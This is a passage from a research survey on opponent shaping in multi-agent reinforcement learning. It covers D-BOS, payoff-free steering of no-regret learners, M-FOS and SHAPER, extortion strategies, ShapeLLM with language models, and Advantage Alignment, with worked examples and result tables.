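Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, model what the co-player believes. Their method, D-BOS, is for games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players who don't know who the spies are. The agent assumes that observers update their beliefs about its role by Bayes' rule:

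new belief in role *z* ∝ old belief in role *z* × probability that a player with role *z* would act this way

Suppose an observer gives Alice a 50% chance of being a spy and then sees her vote against a mission. If spies do this 60% of the time and loyal players 30% of the time, the observer's suspicion rises to 67%. If Alice as a spy would vote against such missions only 30% of the time, the same as a loyal player, the suspicion stays at 50%. D-BOS differentiates through several successive belief updates like this. It also learns from experience how valuable different beliefs are to Alice, so its own update requires neither the observers' weights nor their payoffs.

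Sane and colleagues show that LOLA has the same mathematical structure, with the co-player's parameters in place of its beliefs and a gradient step in place of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is easier to work with because a belief about a few roles is only a few numbers. But the calculation assumes the observer knows how Alice behaves in each role, including any change she has just made. This was true in the experiments because all agents shared one policy network. An outside observer who still expected spies to vote against missions 60% of the time would become suspicious even after Alice had changed her habits.

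Sane and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that accumulates when Alice misjudges what an observer sees. If ε is the largest resulting error in the logarithm of an action's probability, after *k* updates her estimate of the observer's beliefs can be off by up to 2*k*ε, summed over all roles. Two sets of beliefs cannot differ by more than 2 on this measure, so the bound is uninformative once *k*ε reaches 1. It applies only to observers who follow Bayes' rule.

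In Avalon, agents trained without shaping won 34% of games, and agents trained with D-BOS won 56% when they modelled each observer's viewpoint separately. The standard errors were 3 and 5 percentage points, so the difference is fairly clear. In two other games, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. All the co-players had trained alongside the D-BOS agents, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether the method would work against co-players that had not.

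### When the payoffs are unknown

LOLA, POLA and LOQA all need the co-player's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, asked whether an agent could steer its co-player without knowing them. They call the steering agent the optimizer and its co-player the learner. The two play the same game for many rounds, and the optimizer knows only its own payoffs.

The optimizer knows that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm, which means the learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole game and what the learner actually earned. The optimizer aims for its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to one strategy and letting the learner find the best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions,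 an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimizer cannot always infer enough from the learner's behaviour to reach its Stackelberg value if it doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They give two games that differ only in those payoffs. For any method the optimizer uses, there is some no-regret learner against which it falls short of its Stackelberg value in one of the two games, by a constant amount per round, however long it plays. This happens even if the optimizer knows that the game is one of these two.

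The ultimatum game from the previous section shows how a learner can hide its payoffs. Suppose the responder is the optimizer and knows that the proposer is one of two types. An ordinary proposer prefers fair offers when the acceptance probability *q* is below 5/8. An insured proposer gets its 8 dollars even if the offer is rejected, so it never prefers a fair one. The responder can earn 5 dollars per round from an ordinary proposer by rejecting unfair offers often enough, but at most 2 dollars from an insured one, by accepting every offer.

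The responder might test the proposer by rejecting all unfair offers for the first 1,000 of a million rounds. An ordinary proposer can pretend to be insured and keep making unfair offers, which costs it 5 dollars per round, or 5,000 in total. If the responder then accepts everything, the proposer gets 8 dollars instead of 5 in each of the remaining 999,000 rounds, and the responder loses 3. The proposer has no regret, because unfair offers were its best fixed choice. The responder could make the test a fixed share of the game, but it would then lose a fixed share of its income if the proposer really was insured.

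Zhang and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result, since the learner's algorithm may be tailored to the optimizer's method. It doesn't show that ordinary learning algorithms hide their payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers learners whose regret stays low over every stretch of the game. Many standard algorithms, including online gradient descent, have this property. Such a learner could not keep up the pretence through a long test, because its losses during the test would count as regret. According to Zhang and colleagues, an optimizer can learn to steer these learners without knowing their payoffs in advance. Still, the pretence is profitable in the ultimatum game, so a proposer that anticipates the test has a reason to choose an algorithm that can sustain the pretence.

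### Which knowledge is enough

The impossibility theorem means that an optimizer that knows only that its co-player is a no-regret learner also needs either information about the payoffs or a narrower description of how the co-player learns.

An optimizer facing any no-regret learner can rely on a good enough estimate of the payoffs, except in some borderline games. It doesn't need the learner's parameters or exact learning rule, because it commits to a strategy and waits for the learner to settle on the best reply instead of predicting individual steps. To allow for errors, it keeps a safe distance from the point where the learner would switch to another reply. For example, a responder who estimates this point at *q* = 0.625, give or take 0.05, should accept less than 57.5% of unfair offers.

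But waiting takes a long time. If the learner's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the optimizer's average loss shrinks only with the fourth root of that number, so halving the loss takes sixteen times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rate is essentially the best possible.

The optimizer can also infer the payoffs from play if it knows enough about the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues work out two cases:

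- **The learner always moves towards a better reply.** The optimizer only has to watch the direction of each move. If the proposer becomes fairer at *q* = 0.5 and less fair at *q* = 0.75, the switching point lies in between, and ten such observations locate it to within 0.001. The method works for a learner with two actions, and Zhang and colleagues leave the case of more actions open.
- **The learner follows a known formula with known step sizes.** This case covers a family of gradient-like methods called mirror ascent. The optimizer plays each of its own actions many times, averages out the noise in the learner's responses and calculates backwards to the payoffs.

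Even then, the optimizer cannot fully recover the learner's payoffs. Multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the optimizer's action, may leave the learner's behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't hinder steering, because neither change affects the learner's best reply.

It is harmless for LOLA too. An added amount that depends only on Alice's parameters disappears from ∇₁∇₂V², and multiplying Bob's payoffs has the same effect on the shaping term as multiplying the opponent learning rate η. Alice therefore needs only the product of η and the scale of Bob's payoffs. In the ultimatum game with a step size of 0.1, an ordinary proposer changes its probability of a fair offer by +0.10 when *q* is 0.5 and by +0.02 when *q* is 0.6. This difference of −0.8 per unit of *q* is the product that the responder needs. An insured proposer would change its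 probability by −0.30 both times. Two observations would therefore have prevented the most damaging mistake in the previous section, provided that the proposer was a simple gradient learner with no reason to mislead the responder.

In practice, two observations would take many rounds. Zhang and colleagues let each player see the other's exact probabilities, but a real responder sees only individual offers. It would need about 600 of them to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.02, and the proposer would have to keep its policy fixed during that time.

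Someone who can pay the players has another way to learn about them. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator alternates between testing no-regret players and steering them with payments.

### What has to be assumed

Alice can infer Bob's policy by watching him play, provided she sees enough play before his policy changes. To infer the relevant part of his payoffs, she must also already know something about how he learns. The table shows what each method infers.

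| Method | Estimated from play | Known or assumed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA with opponent modelling | Policy parameters | Payoffs, and a single gradient step of a given size |
| POLA with opponent modelling | Policy | Payoffs, the rules of the game, and a learning step that limits changes in behaviour |
| LOQA | Value of each action to the co-player | Payoffs, and softmax choice |
| D-BOS | What observers see, and what their beliefs are worth to the agent | Bayesian updating by observers who know how each role behaves |
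| Zhang and colleagues' algorithms | Relevant part of the payoffs | Type of learning rule, visible probabilities and, for mirror ascent, step sizes |

None of these methods estimates the learning rule. One difficulty is that Bob's moves reflect both his payoffs and his learning rule, so different combinations can explain the same change. For example, when a proposer makes fair offers half the time, adjusting the log-odds with a step size of 0.1 changes its behaviour almost exactly as much as adjusting the probability with a step size of 0.00625. At a probability of 0.9, a proposer adjusting the probability would move nearly eight times as far as one adjusting the log-odds, so a responder could eventually tell the two rules apart. But the responder cannot choose when the proposer reaches 0.9, and measuring such small changes would take tens of thousands of offers.

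With a long enough record, Alice could compare several candidate learning rules and keep the one that best predicts Bob's past changes. This helps only if one of the candidates is close to his real rule and he keeps learning the same way. If a developer retrains Bob with a new objective or a different algorithm, Alice's estimate of his policy will soon reflect the change, but her record of how he used to learn may no longer help her predict how he will respond to her.

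## Can an agent shape a co-player it cannot see inside?

If Alice can practise on Bob, she does not have to work out how he learns. She can play one way, let him learn from it for a while, and add up her rewards, then reset his learning and try a different way of playing. Model-free shaping methods such as M-FOS automate this process.

### A game made of games

Lu and colleagues treat the training of M-FOS, outlined in the first section, as a larger game in which each move is a whole episode of an ordinary game, such as one long repeated prisoner's dilemma. The episodes that Alice plays with the same Bob, 100 of them in the simplest games, make up one trial. Both policies change after each episode, and Alice's total is the sum of her returns:

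θ²ₜ₊₁ = f(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

θ¹ₜ₊₁ = μ(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

Alice's total for the trial = V¹(θ¹₁, θ²₁) + V¹(θ¹₂, θ²₂) + … + V¹(θ¹₁₀₀, θ²₁₀₀)

Here *f* is Bob's learning rule, and μ is a neural network that picks Alice's next policy. Alice looks for the μ with the highest average total reward, so she can accept losses in early episodes if they make Bob learn something that benefits her later.

Lu and colleagues searched for μ with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes many networks and keeps the best. The table gives the better of the two results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as an average per round, with LOLA for comparison.

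| Shaper | Co-player | Shaper's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA had an exact model of the naive learner but still earned much less against it than M-FOS did. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one learning step ahead.

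M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but with PPO the two agents reached almost full cooperation, averaging −1.03 and −1.02.

Two M-FOS agents that start training together are independent learners in the larger game, and they can get stuck just as naive learners do in the ordinary one. Lu and colleagues therefore started with only naive co-players and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

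### How extortion works

Against learners that adapt to it, M-FOS found something close to a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortion strategy fixes the relation between the two players' average payoffs. With the payoffs used here, it is:

Alice's average + 2 = χ × (Bob's average + 2)

Each side of the equation measures how much a player earns above −2, the payoff for mutual defection. If the extortion factor χ is 2, Alice's gain over −2 is twice Bob's, whatever he does. Bob's best reply is still to cooperate, because he can't get more than −2 any other way.

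In one simple version, Alice never cooperates after Bob defects, and cooperates with probability (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after he cooperates. This probability is also her degree of reciprocity, *r*.

| Extortion factor χ | Alice's reciprocity *r* | Alice's average if Bob always cooperates | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1.67 |
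| 10 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −1.86 |
| Limit | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2 |

As the factor grows, *r* falls towards one half, the threshold from the first section below which Bob no longer gains by cooperating. An extortioner therefore reciprocates, but only slightly more than is needed to keep the other player cooperating.

M-FOS's average of −0.51 against naive learners is almost exactly at this limit, but extortion alone doesn't explain it, because the naive learner averaged −2.14 when it could have had at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner updated one gradient step at a time and didn't adapt fast enough to keep up with these switches.

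Lu and colleagues also tried a co-player without this weakness. It was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with payoffs close to the straight line of an extortion strategy. The best reply to an extortioner was to cooperate, so seeing the policy in advance didn't protect the co-player.

An agent can also lose by making its threat too late. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA goes straight after a single update. M-FOS started each trial with a random policy, so it had to swerve, and it averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. Two LOLA agents averaged −86 each because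 neither swerved.

### Larger games and SHAPER

In the Coin Game, M-FOS no longer had access to its co-player's policy parameters and received only the moves from the previous episode. One network summarised those moves, and another used the summary to play the next episode. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a naive learner, which scored −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.56, compared with 4.25 each for two naive learners.

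*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* replaced the two networks with a single one, SHAPER, whose memory carries over between episodes and clears only when a trial ends. SHAPER can therefore track how a co-player changes over several updates, as well as what it did in the last one. ShapeLLM later adapted model-free shaping to language models.

In a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds, SHAPER averaged −0.1 per round against naive learners, which averaged −2.8. When the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, which had not happened during training, SHAPER switched to exploiting it and averaged −0.8, while a version that kept no memory between episodes averaged −1.25.

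The SHAPER experiments also weaken the evidence from the Coin Game. A shaper that has already learned to navigate the grid can pick up every coin before a beginner reaches one. The beginner then has nothing to learn from, and the shaper's high score may show only that it is faster.

The researchers therefore added a harder game, in which agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens on a grid, and the mix they hold determines how they play a prisoner's dilemma when they meet. SHAPER's influence benefited both players about equally. It scored 22.4 per episode and its naive co-player 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. In early episodes SHAPER picked up most of the tokens, especially the "defect" ones, so the co-player earned its first rewards with "cooperate" tokens and learned to prefer them.

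### What model-free shaping still needs

These methods need a very large number of trials. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a shaper against naive learners in a short version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shaper met 128 learners in each of 3,000 training rounds, or 384,000 learners in total. Each learner started from a stored set of parameters and learned over 20 episodes, and its new parameters were then discarded. Training took about 1.2 billion rounds of the game.

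The co-player must also learn faster than the shaper. Bob updates after every episode and Alice only after every trial, so she can see how her play affects his learning. If Bob also updated only between trials, she would not see him learn. This makes her position similar to the optimizer's in Zhang and colleagues' work. Two companies may each have a reason to want the slower agent, but only one can have it.

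An agent with simulation access to its co-player can compute how to shape it without any white-box access. M-FOS did better than LOLA against naive learners because it took 100 learning steps into account. Meulemans and colleagues note that LOLA's derivatives carry more detailed information when its model of the co-player is accurate, but can do harm when the model is inaccurate.

Simulation access fully replaces white-box access as a source of information about Bob only if Alice's developer can run the real Bob. Otherwise the developer has to build a stand-in and guess Bob's objective and learning rule, which a LOLA agent would need to know but Alice doesn't. In the ultimatum game, for example, a responder that had practised only with ordinary proposers would learn to reject unfair offers, and would then lose money to an insured proposer that doesn't care about rejection.

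The developer can reduce this risk by using many kinds of stand-in, so that Alice learns to tell them apart by how they play. SHAPER's reaction to the co-player that stopped learning suggests a shaper can cope with some surprises. Its results against other shapers are less encouraging. In the token game, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* paired agents that had trained only against naive learners. SHAPER scored 16.5 with another SHAPER, and M-FOS scored 16.3 with another M-FOS. When SHAPER met M-FOS, they scored 7.3 and 5.1.

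### Why mutual extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues found that training an agent to extort naive learners can make it cooperative if the agent also meets others like itself.

Meulemans and colleagues first studied the prisoner's dilemma with five-parameter policies and exact gradients, which amounts to full white-box access. Shapers that trained against naive learners came close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, even when the shapers started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

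The threshold for reciprocity explains why this can happen. Suppose Alice and Bob both extort with a factor of 2, so each cooperates 80% of the time after the other has cooperated and never after a defection. Even if they both cooperate in the first round, each one's chance of cooperating falls to 80% in the second, 64% in the third and so on towards zero, so both end up with a payoff near −2.

However, each now faces a co-player with an *r* of 0.8, which is above the threshold, so an ordinary gradient step leads both to cooperate more.

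This arithmetic doesn't show whether they become more reciprocal or just more forgiving. Training with naive learners helps make them reciprocal, because an agent that cooperates with defectors cannot teach a naive learner to cooperate. In a pool of naive learners and shapers, the naive learners pull the shapers away from defection and towards extortion, and the shapers pull one another from extortion towards cooperation. Even agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate with one another in such a pool, but in a pool of only shapers they kept defecting.

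Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment without white-box access. Four shapers with recurrent networks saw only the moves in their games, and three quarters of their opponents were naive learners. The shapers were not told which kind of opponent they had, but they learned to recognise it from its play. They cooperated with other shapers and extorted the naive learners, so agents that could be exploited did not receive cooperation on equal terms.

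This worked only with the right division of credit between present and future rewards. A naive learner plays a batch of *B* games in parallel and averages over them before it updates, so one move by the shaper has only 1/*B* of the influence on that update, but the update affects all *B* later games. Meulemans and colleagues therefore give each move this credit:

credit = (1/B) × rest of the current game + (1/B) × later episodes, summed over all B games

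M-FOS's policy-gradient rule, as reconstructed from its published code, leaves out the first 1/*B* factor. With batches of 16, it gives the current game 16 times too much weight, which favours immediate gains from defection. Training the same network with this rule led the whole group to defect. Lu and colleagues had reached cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with simpler policies and exact returns, so the correction may matter mainly for agents that must learn from samples.

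The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate. Alice simulates Bob as a naive learner, but starts from his actual policy. If she simulates only one or two learning steps, he stays close to his real policy, which is to reciprocate, so she has to account for his resistance to extortion as well as her ability to influence his learning. After 20 simulated steps, he has become an ordinary naive learner, and she has only the incentive to extort him.

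In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when each imagined the other taking a few naive learning steps, but they earned little when each imagined many. One of the 20-step policies extorted a new naive learner that trained against it, so the pair had done badly because each agent was trying to extort the other, not because they had gone back to unconditional defection. Their results improved when the update also included the ordinary gradient, which is based on the co-player's current policy.

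### In-context learners take the naive learner's place

Meulemans and colleagues still had to create naive learners, restart them and keep the shapers on a slower schedule. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without doing any of this. Their agents are sequence models (small recurrent networks) that take in the whole game so far before each move.

The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents received no label identifying their opponent. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to play much as they would in an endless game.

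Some random strategies reward cooperation and others don't. To do well against all of them, an agent has to work out during the game which kind it is facing and adapt without changing its weights. This in-context learning replaces the naive learner's updates. Because each agent adapts quickly within a game, as Bob did, others can shape it. It can also learn to shape others, because its weights change slowly between games, as Alice's did.

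Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that treats the other agent as part of the environment. The other was their own, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which the network learns to predict both players' moves and the agent's rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then adjusts its choice:

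π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) × exp(β Q̂(x, a))

Here *x* is the game so far, p(a | x) is the network's prediction of the agent's own next move, Q̂ is the simulated return from move *a*, and β sets how strongly that return counts. The network then trains on the new games, and the cycle repeats. A PPI agent therefore has a simulator of its co-player, learned only from moves and rewards.

Both methods led to cooperation, on average over 10 runs with different random seeds. Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed cause one step at a time:

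1. They trained a PPI agent against random fixed strategies only. Within a single game, it worked out which strategy it was facing and moved to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the new one learned to exploit this by extorting it.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during their games, and the weight updates then strengthened the change.
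4. They looked at agents partway through training in the full pool. Against each other, these agents tried extortion at the start of a game and then cooperated more. Against fixed strategies unlike tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

The evidence is clearer for PPI than for A2C. In the second step, the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with a fairly regular extortion policy. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular and looked more like a trick that worked on one opponent. In the third step, pairs of A2C extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some of the five runs could later fall back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also prove that PPI training has at least one stable point under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't establish whether the agents cooperate there.

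This set-up needs much less access than M-FOS or LOLA. No agent has access to another's parameters, payoffs or learning rule, and random fixed strategies take almost no effort to produce. But half the games still require another learning agent to be available throughout training. Weis and colleagues report cooperation between agents that learned in the same pool, so their result doesn't show how such an agent would fare with one that another company had trained separately.

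### When agents know whom they face

Weis and colleagues also tested whether cooperation survived when they removed parts of the set-up. In one variant, they took away the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only against another learning agent. PPI agents, which normally start from a model of games between random fixed strategies, started from random moves instead. Both kinds of agent ended in mutual defection. Without varied opponents, they had no reason to learn to adapt within a game, so an extortioner had no adaptation to exploit.

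In the other variant, the agents still played against the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing. If the opponent was a fixed strategy, they received its probabilities of cooperating in every situation. If it was another learning agent, they received a row of zeros, which identified it as a learner and revealed nothing else. These agents also ended in mutual defection.

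More information about opponents therefore led to less cooperation. Against a fixed strategy, an agent could work out the best reply from the numbers without watching how the opponent played. Against a learner, the zeros allowed it to use a separate policy. The mixed pool had in effect split into two unrelated tasks, and the games between learners were much like those in the variant without fixed strategies, where agents had also ended up defecting.

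This suggests a risk in some forms of disclosure. A register that listed simple agents' strategies and marked all others only as "learning" would provide roughly the same information. Training agents with such a register from the start could remove the uncertainty that had made them adaptable and open to one another's influence.

The experiment doesn't test mutual transparency, because the learning agents never saw each other's weights, policies or intentions. They therefore couldn't make their cooperation depend on how the other would decide. Hutter's experiments with transparent opponents come closer to that case. The labels were also present throughout training, so this variant doesn't test whether an agent that had already learned to adapt and reciprocate would continue to do so after finding out whom it was facing.

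## What has been shown with language models?

Most agents in the earlier experiments began training with random policies, whereas a language model begins with habits from human text and later training, which often favour cooperation. In late 2025, two groups trained language models with methods that don't use the co-player's weights. Researchers at University College London trained a model to shape another as it learned, and a group in Montreal trained models to cooperate without letting others exploit them.

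### Shaping through the prompt

ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. SHAPER stores what it has observed in a recurrent network's memory, which ordinary language models don't have, so ShapeLLM puts this information in the prompt. Before each move, the prompt gives the shaper the payoffs, the previous round's result, and how many times each of the four possible results has occurred in the trial. The shaper answers with one letter, such as C or D.

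Both players ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The researchers kept the model's own weights fixed and used PPO to train adapters, small sets of additional weights. The co-player was a naive learner that saw only the payoffs and the previous round, and it updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated after each trial of five episodes.

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round over five or ten training runs. The last column is calculated from the game's payoffs and gives the highest average the co-player could have guaranteed itself, whatever the shaper did.

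| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player | Co-player's guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0. The co-player could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it averaged 0.10. The two averages imply that in about 97% of rounds, the co-player cooperated while the shaper defected.

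As with M-FOS, extortion alone can't explain the shaper's average of 3.96. The co-player could guarantee itself an average of 1, and if it had earned at least that, the shaper could have averaged at most 3.67. The higher score therefore depends on a weakness in how the co-player learned.

That weakness may have been a lack of exploration. A learner that cooperates almost every time rarely tries defection, so it gets little evidence that defection would bring a higher reward. The researchers met a similar problem when they listed the actions in a different order in the prompt. Both models then started out cooperating 99% of the time, and some runs kept doing so until the researchers added a bonus for varied play.

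Still, pairs of naive learners did discover defection, so the shaper's behaviour during training must have made a difference. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, then slowly reduced it until almost always defecting.

In Chicken, the co-player swerved, which earned it 1 and is the best reply to a driver who always goes straight. Two naive learners also ended with one going straight and the other swerving, but either could win, so each averaged 2 over many runs. The shaper went straight more often early in training and won consistently.

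The Stag Hunt result is the most encouraging. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts a stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, whereas every pair with a shaper hunted stags. However, neither hunter gains by abandoning a joint stag hunt, so the shaper only had to solve a coordination problem.

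The paper also reports cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper earned an average reward of 5.88 and its co-player 2.86. The researchers had raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which is more than the 4 it could get by defecting. The shaper therefore no longer faced a dilemma, although its co-player still did. A developer could use such a reward to teach cooperation to a self-interested learner, but with the ordinary payoffs, a shaper trained by the same method exploited its co-player.

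### How much depended on this particular co-player

M-FOS trains the shaper against a co-player that starts afresh in every trial. In ShapeLLM, both players start training from their initial policies. Only the shaper's counts reset between trials, and the paper doesn't mention resetting the co-player.

If the researchers never reset the co-player, the shaper needed less than simulation access, because it played one long series of games against a single learner. But the result would also be narrower, since the scores come from pairs that had trained together and don't show whether a trained shaper could shape a new learner.

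The researchers checked whether the shaper's additional information was enough to explain its success. They paired two naive learners and gave one the counts for the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still ended up defecting. In Chicken, the better-informed learner won 80% of the runs, but it lost every run after the researchers renamed the other player's actions from S and G to N and M. The new letters changed how often the other model swerved at the start. ShapeLLM also won against the co-player with renamed actions.

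This control does not show which of the shaper's other advantages mattered. The shaper's counts and the return it trained on both covered a whole trial, and it updated less often than its co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma, its step size was also a tenth of the co-player's.

The exploitation was fairly robust to changes in the co-player's starting policy. When the researchers used other letters for the actions, the co-player initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, depending on the letters, and the shaper averaged between 3.95 and 3.99 in all three cases. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and its co-player 0.53. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and co-players, partly because the default settings gave inconsistent results. An agent that meets an unfamiliar co-player only once could not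 adjust its settings this way.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked what happens when language models learn from repeated dilemmas without any shaping. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters, in three games of ten rounds each:

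- **The prisoner's dilemma.** The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't name the game, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, both agents know all the values, and they state their claims at the same time.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends the other a message in its own words before they make their claims, and both see the hands and claims afterwards.

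If the claims in Trust-and-Split total more than ten coins, the agents share the coins in proportion to their claims. Two agents that always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 per round over many rounds. If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100, and each averages 50 per round as long as they take turns winning.

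Each agent learned to increase its own return with a standard method that makes moves more likely if they come from games that went better than average for the agent. All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out more cooperative and became greedy during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

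Foerster and colleagues found the same tendency in small networks, so the models' cooperative habits from earlier training did not prevent it. Rewarding each agent for its own results was enough to produce greedy agents, without anyone designing them that way.

### Advantage Alignment, term by term

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. Ordinary training makes Alice's move at time *t* more likely in proportion to her advantage A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

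A¹ₜ + βγ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) × A²ₜ

- **A¹ₜ** is how much better the result of the current move is for Alice than she could expect on average.
- **The sum in brackets** measures how well things have gone for Alice so far. The discount factor γ is below 1, so recent rounds count more.
- **A²ₜ** is how much better than average the current move's result is for Bob.
- **β** sets the strength of the added term. With β at zero, only ordinary training remains.

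Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming, as LOQA does, that Bob chooses an action more often the more valuable it is to him. Suppose one of Bob's earlier moves turned out well for Alice. She would benefit if he made such moves more often, and she can make them more valuable to him by acting in his favour afterwards. The formula therefore gives extra credit to her later moves that help Bob, in proportion to how much his earlier move helped her, and adds up this credit over all his earlier moves.

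In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 2. This example uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values from Piche and colleagues' version of the game, and considers only the last two rounds. If Bob's previous move left Alice 2 better off than average, the credit for cooperating now is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 0.62, so training makes cooperation more likely. If his previous move left her 2 worse off, the credit is −2.62, and training discourages cooperation even more than it would without the added term. Alice therefore learns to return both favours and injuries, much like tit-for-tat.

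The formula doesn't include Bob's parameters or gradients. It includes his advantage, A²ₜ, which Alice's developer calculates from his rewards. To do this, Duque and colleagues train a separate network on those rewards to predict Bob's return, while Piche and colleagues compare his return in each game with his average return in other games that began from the same random seed. With more than two players, as in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, the formula requires the advantages of every other agent.

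Bob's learning rule is still an assumption. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term also consists of products of the two players' advantages, if the co-player's policy has a suitable form. In LOLA's term, β is the opponent's learning rate. Piche and colleagues chose β for each game by trying several values, rather than estimating it from anyone's behaviour. The agents stayed greedy when β was too low, and when it was too high they could increase the added term by themselves doing worse than expected.

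Alice needs Bob's rewards only during training, and in play she sees what any other player would see. In Trust-and-Split, an agent doesn't know the other's hand when it chooses its message and claim, but the training calculation uses rewards that depend on both hands. Duque and colleagues had made all values public in their own negotiation game, because access to the co-player's values would otherwise have given their method an unfair advantage over ordinary training.

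The rewards were easy to obtain because the agents trained against current and earlier copies of themselves. A company whose agent will face another company's agent could use the same procedure, but copies of its own agent may not be realistic enough opponents.

### What the method achieved

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, with eight training runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and lost little more than the first round to an agent that always defected. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games, listing the first-named agent's payoff first.

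| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| A cooperator and a greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

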